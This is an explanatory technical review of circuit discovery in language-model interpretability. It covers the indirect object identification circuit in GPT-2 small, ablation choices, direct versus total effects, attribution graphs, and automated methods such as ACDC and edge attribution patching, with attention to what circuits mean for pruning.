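# Completeness and faithfulness in circuit discovery for language models

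## Circuits in language models and how parts of a model are switched off

A circuit is a small set of a language model's internal parts that together produce one behaviour, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. The usual evidence for a circuit is an isolation test, in which researchers switch off everything outside the proposed circuit, run the model on prompts that call for the behaviour, and check how closely the answers match those of the intact model.

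Engineers have begun to use circuits to change models as well as explain them. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that uses a circuit to guide pruning (removing parts of a model for good), storing some parts at lower numerical precision, rewriting facts and retraining selected weights. For these uses, people need to predict from the circuit what happens when part of the model is removed or rewritten, and the isolation test does not establish that they can. It checks whether the circuit matches the model's answers with everything else switched off, whereas pruning and editing change a model whose other parts all keep running, and some of those parts may do the same job.

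Recent evidence suggests that switching off one task's circuit often harms other tasks too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, then removed each circuit and measured the effect on every task. For circuits built from the models' larger units, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing random units of the same kinds. But it harmed the other tasks almost as much, so it would be hard to use such a circuit to prune one task without affecting others. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, report that circuits which reproduce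 nearly all of a model's right answers can fail to reproduce most of its errors.

### The transformer as a graph

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic training task is to predict the next token (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

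These models are transformers, and most circuit work relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token. In each layer, attention heads and MLP blocks read from the stream and add their results back into it. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query at the position where it will write and compares it with a key at each position so far. Where the two match well, the head attends to that position and copies over a transformed version of what the stream holds there, called the value. An MLP block is a small network that transforms the information at each position separately.

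Neither kind of component overwrites the stream, so at the end the stream is a plain sum:

final stream = token and position code + all attention head outputs + all MLP outputs

The model then multiplies this sum by a fixed matrix to get the logits. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that because this step is linear, one can split each logit into a contribution from every component. A rescaling step just before the matrix slightly complicates the split in practice. Adding each component's output to the sum also makes it available to every later component. A head can therefore affect the answer directly, through its own term in the sum, or indirectly, by changing what later components compute.

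This gives a graph whose nodes are the components. An edge runs from one component to another wherever the first one's output enters the second one's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used in much of this research, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the token input and the logits) and roughly 32,000 edges. The edge count is so high because researchers usually treat a head's query, key and value as three separate inputs. A head in the last layer can read from 144 earlier nodes through each of these inputs, so it has 432 incoming edges. A circuit is a subgraph made up of selected nodes or edges.

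Researchers can choose how finely to divide a model into nodes. Splitting each MLP block into its individual neurons raises the number of nodes in the models that Li and Subramani studied from between 234 and 1,188 to several hundred thousand. The neuron-level circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

### The indirect object identification circuit

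*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard test case, a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. The task can be solved by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Across 100,000 such sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

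The published circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Number | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
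| Induction heads | 4 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the token "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Move names to the output mainly when the name movers are missing |

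Information flows roughly down the table. At the second "John", two groups of heads can locate the first one. The S-inhibition heads carry that result to the final token, "to", where the name movers operate. The signal they carry contains both the identity of the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by feeding in altered versions of each, and found that position had more than twice the effect of identity.

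Half of the 26 heads (the name movers, the negative name movers and the backups) are in the circuit because they directly affect the output. The other thirteen work by altering later heads. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the prediction, which would reduce the loss when the model is wrong. The backups are the most loosely defined group. The researchers noticed them only after knocking out the name movers, and included the eight heads outside the other groups whose effect then exceeded 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble ordinary name movers.

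This circuit contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all twelve MLP blocks running. Knocking out any single block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all eleven of these together made the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The 26 heads therefore account for how information moves between words when the rest of the model is intact, and GPT-2 small could not be expected to work if it were pruned down to them.

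### Clean prompts, corrupted prompts and the logit difference

To find out what a component does on a task, researchers compare two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is very similar but changes or removes the information that determines the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the basic experiment as three runs. The first uses the clean prompt, say "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the output of every component. The second uses a corrupted prompt about the Colosseum. The third repeats the corrupted run with one component's output replaced by its stored clean value. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer. This replacement is called patching. Researchers also patch corrupted values into a clean run to see whether the behaviour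 is lost.

For IOI, the usual corrupted prompt, called an ABC prompt, has three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats, so there is no single right answer. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" instead flips the answer to "John". A head that registers only that some name has occurred twice gives the same output on the clean and flipped prompts, so patching between them will not detect it, while patching with an ABC prompt will. A third method adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda found that it picks out different heads from word replacement, and that it made duplicate token head 0.10 look harmful when other evidence indicates that it helps. They suspect the noise pushes the model into internal states that never occur on real text, and they recommend replacing words.

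Researchers mostly measure success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on IOI. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The measure suits circuit work because logits are sums of contributions. It also registers components that work against the answer, which Zhang and Nanda found plain probability can miss. However, it does not register changes that affect only the logits of words other than the two names. Such changes can matter because GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, so around half of its prediction concerns other words.

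### What goes in the place of a missing part

Ablation, or knockout, switches off a component by replacing its output with a value that lacks the task information. The output needs a replacement because later components still take it as input. Researchers disagree about which value to use.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This removes everything the component contributed, including any constant part that later components rely on as a baseline, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only what varies across those prompts, so the choice of reference set determines what is ablated. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over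 ABC prompts, separately for each template to keep the grammar intact.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a single other prompt. This removes information about the original prompt but adds information about the other one. For example, a name mover's output from a sentence about Gary pushes the model towards "Gary". Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the harm from added information spoofing and the loss of the original information deletion. Choosing a prompt that shares most of its words with the original reduces spoofing, but the replacement output may then reveal something about the original prompt.

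Their own proposal, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with a constant, which they tune by gradient descent to keep the ablated model as close as possible to the intact one. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any of them, and the remaining damage is closer to what deletion alone would cause. For the typical head or MLP block on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the apparent damage from zeroing a component comes from inserting zeros rather than from deleting the component's information.

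The choice of ablation matters for pruning because a deleted head contributes zero to the residual stream. The pruning function in Seth and colleagues' library, for example, sets the contributions of the lowest-scoring heads and MLP blocks to zero. Validating a circuit with mean or optimal ablation therefore tests it against a gentler removal than pruning.

Researchers also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that a circuit's score can depend heavily on such choices.

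### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three requirements for a circuit. It is faithful if it behaves like the full model when everything outside it (its complement) is ablated. It is complete if it contains all the parts the model uses for the task, so that the circuit and the model still agree after researchers ablate the same components in both. It is minimal if every component in it is needed. Researchers still use these requirements. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, applies them to newer models such as SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

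Completeness comes closest to the engineer's question because it is the only one of the three that compares the circuit with a damaged model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the word in a narrower sense: a circuit is complete if ablating it does about as much damage as ablating the entire model. This is the case of the older requirement in which the whole circuit is knocked out at once.

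## Choosing between direct, indirect and total effects

Before researchers look for a circuit, they have to choose a criterion for including components, and that choice largely determines what the circuit will leave out. The usual criterion is the size of a component's effect on the model's answer, but a component's direct and indirect effects can differ greatly in size and even in sign.

### Three effects and a worked example

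Suppose a researcher ablates one component and lets the model recompute everything after it. The resulting change in the logit difference is the component's total effect. The direct effect is the part of that change that comes from the component's own term in the sum, with every other component's output held at its original value. The indirect effect is the rest, which comes from later components responding to the altered stream. Because the final stream is a sum, the three fit together exactly as long as the rescaling step before the logits stays fixed:

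total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

An effect is positive if the component raises the logit difference, so that removing it lowers the score.

A small invented model illustrates the differences. Its logit difference on a clean prompt is 2.5, of which component A writes 2.0 and a constant 0.5 comes from elsewhere in the model. Component B writes nothing towards the answer, but it affects what A writes, for instance by supplying the query that makes A attend to the right word. Without B, A writes only 0.5. Component C is a backup that writes 0 when A is present and 1.6 when A is missing.

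| What is running | A writes | C writes | Constant | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The model without A | – | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| The model without B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Circuit {A} alone | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Circuit {A, B} alone | 2.0 | – | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A has a direct effect of 2.0, but removing it lowers the score only from 2.5 to 2.1, so its total effect is 0.4. Its indirect effect is −1.6 because C compensates when A is removed. B has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 1.5, all of it indirect. C scores zero on all three measures because it does nothing while A is in place.

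Selecting by direct effect keeps A and drops B. The circuit {A} scores only 1.0 on its own, because A without B writes a quarter of its usual amount, while {A, B} matches the whole model at 2.5. Ranking by total effect reverses the order, with B well ahead of A. Pruning this model by direct effect would remove B as useless, which lowers the score by 1.5, and keep A, whose removal lowers it by 0.4. Neither ranking picks out C. Finding C requires a test that knocks out A first, which is the kind of test the completeness requirement calls for.

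In GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit, the name movers resemble A, the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers' attention, resemble B, and the backup name movers resemble C.

### Reading direct effects off a single run

Direct effects are popular partly because they take so little work to compute. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, set out the calculation for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. For a component f on a prompt p:

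contribution of f to the logits = W_U f(p) / RMS_p

Here f(p) is the vector that the component writes into the stream at the final token, and W_U is the unembedding, the fixed matrix that turns the stream into logits. RMS_p is the root mean square of the final stream, by which Chinchilla divides the stream before applying the matrix. For a logit difference, only two rows of the matrix matter:

contribution of f to the logit difference = (u_right − u_wrong) · f(p) / RMS_p

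where u_right and u_wrong are the rows for the right and wrong answers. This is direct logit attribution.

The formula normalises by the RMS from the original run, although removing a component would change the RMS a little. Lieberum and colleagues found the change small for most components, because the last few layers contribute most of the final stream's size. They warn that the approximation may therefore fail for zero-ablations in those layers. GPT-2 small has a slightly different normalisation, and Wang and colleagues left the scaling out when they compared what heads write with the logits of names, after finding that approximating it was complicated and gave much the same results.

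One run of the model gives the contributions of all components. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP block, which makes 5,200 components. To get their total effects, a researcher would have to patch each one separately and rerun the model each time.

The direct contributions also add up. In the invented model, A contributes 2.0, B and C contribute nothing, and the constant adds 0.5, which makes exactly 2.5. The total effects of A, B and C add up to 1.9, which does not correspond to any quantity in the model. Saying that a set of components supplies 80% of the effect therefore has a clear meaning for direct effects but not for total effects.

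The third advantage is that the same projection gives a component's contribution to every word in the vocabulary, so a person can see which words it promotes. Wang and colleagues used this to check that the name movers copy names. They took the residual stream at each name, computed what a head would write if it attended fully to that name, and converted the result to logits. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. With the sign reversed, the negative name movers scored 98%, against 12% for an average head.

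Direct logit attribution implicitly compares a component's output with zero, so it counts anything the component writes on every prompt, even if it is unrelated to the task. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, compare with a corrupted prompt instead. Just before the final normalisation in the corrupted run, they replace the component's output with its output from the clean run. Later components don't receive the change, so only the direct effect remains. They then subtract this from the total effect to get the indirect effect. The two baselines can give quite different results. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and 1.5 on the corrupted one, direct logit attribution gives a contribution of 2.0, while the swap gives a direct effect of 0.5.

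A component's measured effect also depends on which logits are compared. On multiple-choice questions, Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each component raised the logit of the right letter relative to the average for A, B, C and D. This isolates the choice between letters, but it misses components that raise all four logits equally and so make the model answer with a letter at all. The researchers found several such components and set them aside, which is reasonable when studying how the model picks the right letter, but someone pruning the model would want to keep them.

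### Path patching and what counts as direct

Direct logit attribution covers only the last step, from a component to the logits. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to measure the effect of one head on any later part of the model. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on an ABC prompt, in which no name repeats, and store every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sending head's output replaced by its ABC value and every other head held at its stored clean value. Record what now arrives at the receiver, which may be the logits or an input to a later head.
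3. If the receiver is a head, run the clean prompt once more, feed the recorded input to that head, and let everything after it recompute normally.
4. Measure the change in the logit difference, and average it over many prompts.

With the logits as the receiver, patching the name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) greatly lowered the logit difference, and patching the negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) greatly raised it. Wang and colleagues then made the name movers' queries the receiver. They did not use the values because the name movers seem simply to copy them, or the keys because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about which name will repeat. Patching four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, into the queries lowered the logit difference. Repeating this step identifies heads further back in the circuit.

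A component like B, which has no direct effect on the answer, can therefore still have a large direct effect on A. A researcher who works backwards one receiver at a time will find B, but would miss it by stopping after the first round, when the logits are the only receiver. Automated searches work the same way on a larger scale.

"Direct" has a looser meaning in path patching than in direct logit attribution. Wang and colleagues hold the other heads fixed in step 2 but let the MLP blocks recompute, so an effect that passes through an MLP block counts as direct. A head that influences the answer only through the last MLP block would have a direct effect under path patching but none under direct logit attribution. Two circuits that each consist of the heads with direct effects can therefore contain different heads.

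Selecting components by their direct effect on the logits also excludes work that the model does at earlier words. A transformer predicts the next token from the residual stream at the final position only, so information written at an earlier position can affect the prediction only if a later head moves it to the final position. In the indirect object circuit, nine heads (the previous token, duplicate token and induction heads) write at "went" or at the second "John". What they write there has exactly zero direct effect on the prediction after "to", but the name movers depend on it to favour "Mary" over "John".

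Poonia and Jain's results show how much the choice of effect can matter in a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They gave the model a persona, such as a good student or an Asian student, and had it answer multiple-choice questions. They then patched between prompts that differed only in a single persona token, where one persona led to the right answer and the other did not. MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had the largest total effects. Among the MLP layers, only those near the end of the model had any direct effect. Patching the first MLP layer at the persona token alone had almost as much effect as patching it at every position. A circuit that included only MLP layers with direct effects would therefore have left out the early layers that first process the persona.

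### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues applied both measures to Chinchilla, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. They wanted to know how it finds the letter for the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer. This seems to be a separate skill from identifying the answer. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about what guessing would give. The smaller model scored 32% when the researchers tested it on the text of the answers instead.

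They computed the direct effect of every head and MLP block on the right letter, averaged over 128 prompts. Together, 45 nodes (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of all the positive direct effect. The head with the largest direct effect, head 62 of layer 40 (L40 H62), is one of what they call correct letter heads, which attend from the final token to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit.

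As a check, the researchers took the outputs of all 45 nodes from one question and patched them into a run on another question with a different right answer. The model then mostly gave the right letter for the first question, with most of its usual accuracy. This is good evidence that information about the answer passes through these nodes. It does not show that the nodes could produce the answer without the rest of the model, because the patched outputs came from a run in which all the upstream components were active. Similarly, in the invented model, patching A's clean output of 2.0 into a corrupted run restores the full 2.5 because that output already includes B's contribution, yet the circuit {A} scores 1.0 when it runs alone. Lieberum and colleagues similarly note that this kind of patching finds only a cross-section of the circuit.

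They also patched the 45 nodes one at a time to measure total effects, which matched the direct effects only loosely. The two nodes with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers were not sure why. They suggest that later layers may reduce overly strong logits, but the gap could also come from mixing activations from two prompts or from freezing the normalisation.

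Head L24 H18 showed the reverse pattern, with a small direct effect and a very large total effect. To find out why, Lieberum and colleagues patched the paths from earlier nodes to the correct letter heads' attention inputs at the final token, and L24 H18 had the strongest and most consistent influence. It attends from the final token to the end of the right answer's text, and its output helps form the queries that the correct letter heads use to find the label, so it is a real-model counterpart of B. Its direct effect was large enough to place it among the 45 nodes, but its rank there was a poor guide to its importance.

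The correct letter heads also depend on a diffuse set of MLP blocks, mostly after layer 15, that build up a representation of each letter at the position of its label. This representation has no direct effect on the answer because it is not at the final token, so it could not have qualified the blocks for the list.

Lieberum and colleagues recommend, in principle, using total effects to filter nodes, discarding a node if later nodes cancel out its direct effect. But when they measured total effects on 1,024 prompts, the values varied widely from prompt to prompt, and some nodes with a median total effect of zero still had large effects on particular prompts. When the right answer was B, almost every node had a negative total effect, which the researchers could not explain. They suspected that backup behaviour was distorting the measurements, and decided not to filter their list of nodes.

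This is an argument for direct effects, because patching a component disturbs the model, and the component's total effect includes the model's reaction to that disturbance. If C writes only when A is missing, then C's 1.6 plays no part in how the intact model reaches its answer, and the direct effect of 2.0 better describes what A does. For pruning, however, the reaction is part of the outcome, because the pruned model is missing A and C does write 1.6. Researchers call this self-repair. Direct effects therefore suit an account of how the intact model produced an answer, provided that researchers also trace what the directly acting components depend on. The consequences of removing a single component are better measured by its total effect, using the same kind of ablation as the planned removal.

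### Graphs built from direct effects

More recent work uses direct effects for every step of a computation, not just the last. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which Anthropic has applied to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their nodes are features instead of whole heads and MLP blocks. A feature is a learned unit that is active on only a few tokens and that people can often interpret, for example as preparing to write a word that starts with D.

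Ameisen and colleagues obtain the features by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks. They then replace the blocks with the transcoder. For each prompt, they add error nodes that supply the difference between the transcoder's outputs and the blocks' outputs, so that the new model's output exactly matches the original's on that prompt.

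Three things stand in the way of a simple sum in an ordinary transformer: the MLP blocks, the normalisation, and the attention patterns. The transcoder takes care of the MLP blocks, and Ameisen and colleagues freeze the other two at the values they had on the prompt. With its attention pattern frozen, a head only moves information from fixed positions in fixed proportions, applying the same matrix each time. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, and each edge has an exact value:

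edge from s to t = activation of s × fixed weight from s to t

The edges into a feature add up to its input, just as the components' contributions add up to a logit. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs for models that already have trained transcoders.

When attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" straight to the output. It leaves out the important step, which is that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. They found the same problem on a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to features at the tokens after the label "(B)", but didn't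 show how the model had picked out 1945. Chinchilla uses heads such as L24 H18 for this step. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in cases like these. In the invented model, if B steers A by changing A's attention, a graph with frozen attention has no edge from B to A.

Where an indirect effect runs through other features, though, the graph does contain it, as a path of several edges. To add up such paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale those entering each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the resulting matrix, M² holds the strength of all two-step paths, M³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The overall influence of one node on another is then an entry of

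M + M² + M³ + …

This let them compare how well direct and multi-step effects predict what happens when a feature is removed. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Overall influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the direct edge to the output and then the feature's activation. This result favours including multi-step effects when predicting the effect of removal. However, it covers only single features, and the ablation method held MLP outputs at precomputed values over a range of layers, which suppressed some of the model's response. The graphs also become less reliable with distance from a perturbation. One layer after it, the changes in the substitute model and the original pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably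 over later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues give each graph two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the prompt tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, so a path that ends in an error node still counts for the steps before it. In one representative graph, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.37 and 0.78.

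This completeness is a different property from the one that Wang and colleagues defined. Researchers compute it without removing anything from the model, and they treat the frozen attention patterns as given. A graph of the invented model with no error nodes would score a perfect 1.0 on both measures, even if it left out B because B acts through attention. The scores fall when researchers trim the graph to make it readable. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, trimming the graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

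### Testing direct-effect graphs with adversarial ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also build graphs from direct effects, but they divide up the model's weights instead of its activations. They split each weight matrix into many subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. They train the split so that only a small fraction of the subcomponents matter on a given prompt. They studied a small model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

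To measure the effect of one subcomponent on another, the method computes how sensitive the second one's activation is to the first one's, then multiplies this by the first one's activation and by an estimate of how much it matters on the prompt. The sensitivity calculation excludes paths through any other subcomponent, so indirect effects appear in the graph only as chains of edges. Because the method also splits the query and key matrices, its graphs can include the reasons for a head's attention, which attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out.

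However, the sensitivities hold only for small changes. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one word, a slight change in its query makes almost no difference, so the edge into the query is close to zero. Removing the source of that query might still redirect the head's attention completely. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their edges tend to underestimate the effect of ablation in such cases.

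Their main contribution to measuring what a circuit omits is a harsher test. They use an optimiser to find which subcomponents outside the circuit to ablate, and by how much, to damage the prediction most, rather than ablating everything outside the circuit at once. If the circuit contains everything that matters, no combination of outside ablations should do much harm.

They tried this on the sentence "The princess lost her crown", for which the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The smallest graph they found that passes the ordinary test had only six subcomponents, which form two pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other that a pronoun is likely after "lost". With everything else switched off, this graph gave "her" a probability of 0.895, but under adversarial ablation the probability fell below 0.0005. When they searched for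 a graph that could also withstand adversarial ablation, they found one with 150 subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under adversarial ablation.

| | Full model | 6-part graph | 150-part graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "her", everything outside the graph switched off | 0.586 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her", adversarial ablation outside the graph | – | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

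The six subcomponents can produce "her" when the rest of the model is switched off, but they do not suppress the parts that favour different words. This problem appears only when some of those parts are left on. Both graphs have the same kind of direct edges, so the difference between 6 and 150 nodes comes from the test used to select them, not from the choice between direct and total effects.

A second example is more relevant to pruning. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Ablating the graph's layer 1 attention outputs at the last token reduced this to 0.015 in the full model. Ablating the same outputs in the graph, with everything outside it switched off, left the probability at about 1.000. Someone who relied on the isolated graph would have concluded that layer 1 attention was dispensable. Under adversarial ablation, the probability in the graph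 was 0.021, which correctly indicated that layer 1 attention was needed.

The test can also be too strict. An optimiser with enough freedom may find an odd combination of ablations that exploits noise in parts of the model with no real role in the prediction, and a circuit would have to include those parts to pass. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing the standard on ablations that people might realistically carry out. For pruning, this would mean testing the circuit against the sets of components an engineer is considering removing.

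### Direct effects and circuit size

*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) reports a result that suggests a circuit limited to components with direct effects is not necessarily smaller, even though it admits fewer kinds of component. The study used a transformer that takes in numerical data and writes an equation to fit it, a task called symbolic regression. Its search method tests sets of components together and keeps small sets that perform well. For the model's use of the sine function, with mean ablation, the search found a circuit of 57 components that restored full accuracy, counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top three choices.

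The researchers then ranked the components by what they call direct logit attribution. They ablated every component, then restored them one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all of its components to pass the faithfulness test.

The result applies only partly to direct effects as defined here. Van Breda and Acar ranked the components by ablating each one and measuring the change in the logit while the rest of the model responded, which is a total effect. Their experiment is stronger evidence against ranking components one at a time than against direct effects in particular.

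Judging by the invented model, a ranking by true direct effects would have the same problem. A comes first, and B, with a direct effect of zero, comes after every component that adds even a little to the right answer. A real model may have hundreds of those. A researcher who works down the list can stop early with a small circuit that scores 1.0, or continue until the circuit includes B and scores 2.5, but by then it also contains hundreds of components that the task hardly needs.

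## Searching for the circuit

Component B affects the answer only by changing A's output, so a search has to follow effects through later components to find B. Researchers first did this by hand. The automated methods that followed differ mainly in whether they judge each edge by rerunning the model, using gradients, or training a mask.

### Tracing back by hand

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine that several early studies shared. The researcher works backwards from the logits to the input tokens, in each round keeping the edges with a large effect. Path patching is one way to do this.

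Every round takes a separate run for each candidate sender, and a person has to choose which receivers to follow up. That choice affects what the circuit contains. For example, Wang and colleagues traced what feeds the name movers' queries, so that step would have missed a head that influenced the name movers only through their keys. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) add in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that researchers have often connected heads by looking at where they attend, although strong attention doesn't necessarily mean the connection affects the answer.

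### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the whole graph and removes edges:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Take the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current node, replace its activation with the corrupted value, run the model, and measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's.
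4. If this distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, drop the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If G is the full model and H is the graph that remains, ACDC drops edge e when

KL(G ‖ H without e) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

Each comparison is with the current graph, so τ limits how much a single removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ = 0.01, removing 50 edges that each add 0.004 would bring the divergence to 0.2.

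ACDC recomputes everything after the altered edge, so it counts effects that pass through later components. Conmy and colleagues tested it on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five of that circuit's component types.

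The search takes a lot of compute, mainly because it needs many forward passes. In Khadka's comparison on GPT-2 small, ACDC needed between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour. A larger model has more edges to test, and each pass takes longer.

ACDC tends to miss components that work against the correct answer. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the metric for IOI, the search did not recover the negative name movers, because removing them raises the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds, which also kept many more edges. ACDC also tends to drop redundant edges, because removing one does little harm while its substitute is still in place. The order in which it tests edges can also change the result, as it did in one of the experiments.

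### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as each number in a component's input changes. For an edge from component u to component v:

EAP score = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

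Here z_u is u's output on the clean prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇_v M is the gradient of the metric M with respect to v's input, computed on the clean prompt. The score estimates how much M would change if the edge carried its corrupted value.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions. On the clean prompt u writes (1.0, 0.5), on the corrupted prompt it writes (0.2, 0.9), and the gradient at v's input is (1.5, −0.5). Then

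EAP score = (−0.8 × 1.5) + (0.4 × −0.5) = −1.4

EAP therefore predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 1.4. The gradient accounts for every path from v to the output, so this estimate includes indirect effects.

For each pair of prompts, EAP scores every edge in the model using one forward pass on the corrupted prompt and a forward and a backward pass on the clean one. The researcher averages the scores over many pairs, ranks the edges by absolute value, and keeps the top k.

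The metric can't be KL divergence. The unaltered model's divergence from itself on the clean prompt is zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient is zero and every edge scores zero.

### Flat responses and integrated gradients

A gradient describes how the metric responds to a very small change, but patching often makes a large one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that if the metric is flat around the clean activation, EAP gives an edge a score near zero even when corrupting that edge would have a large effect.

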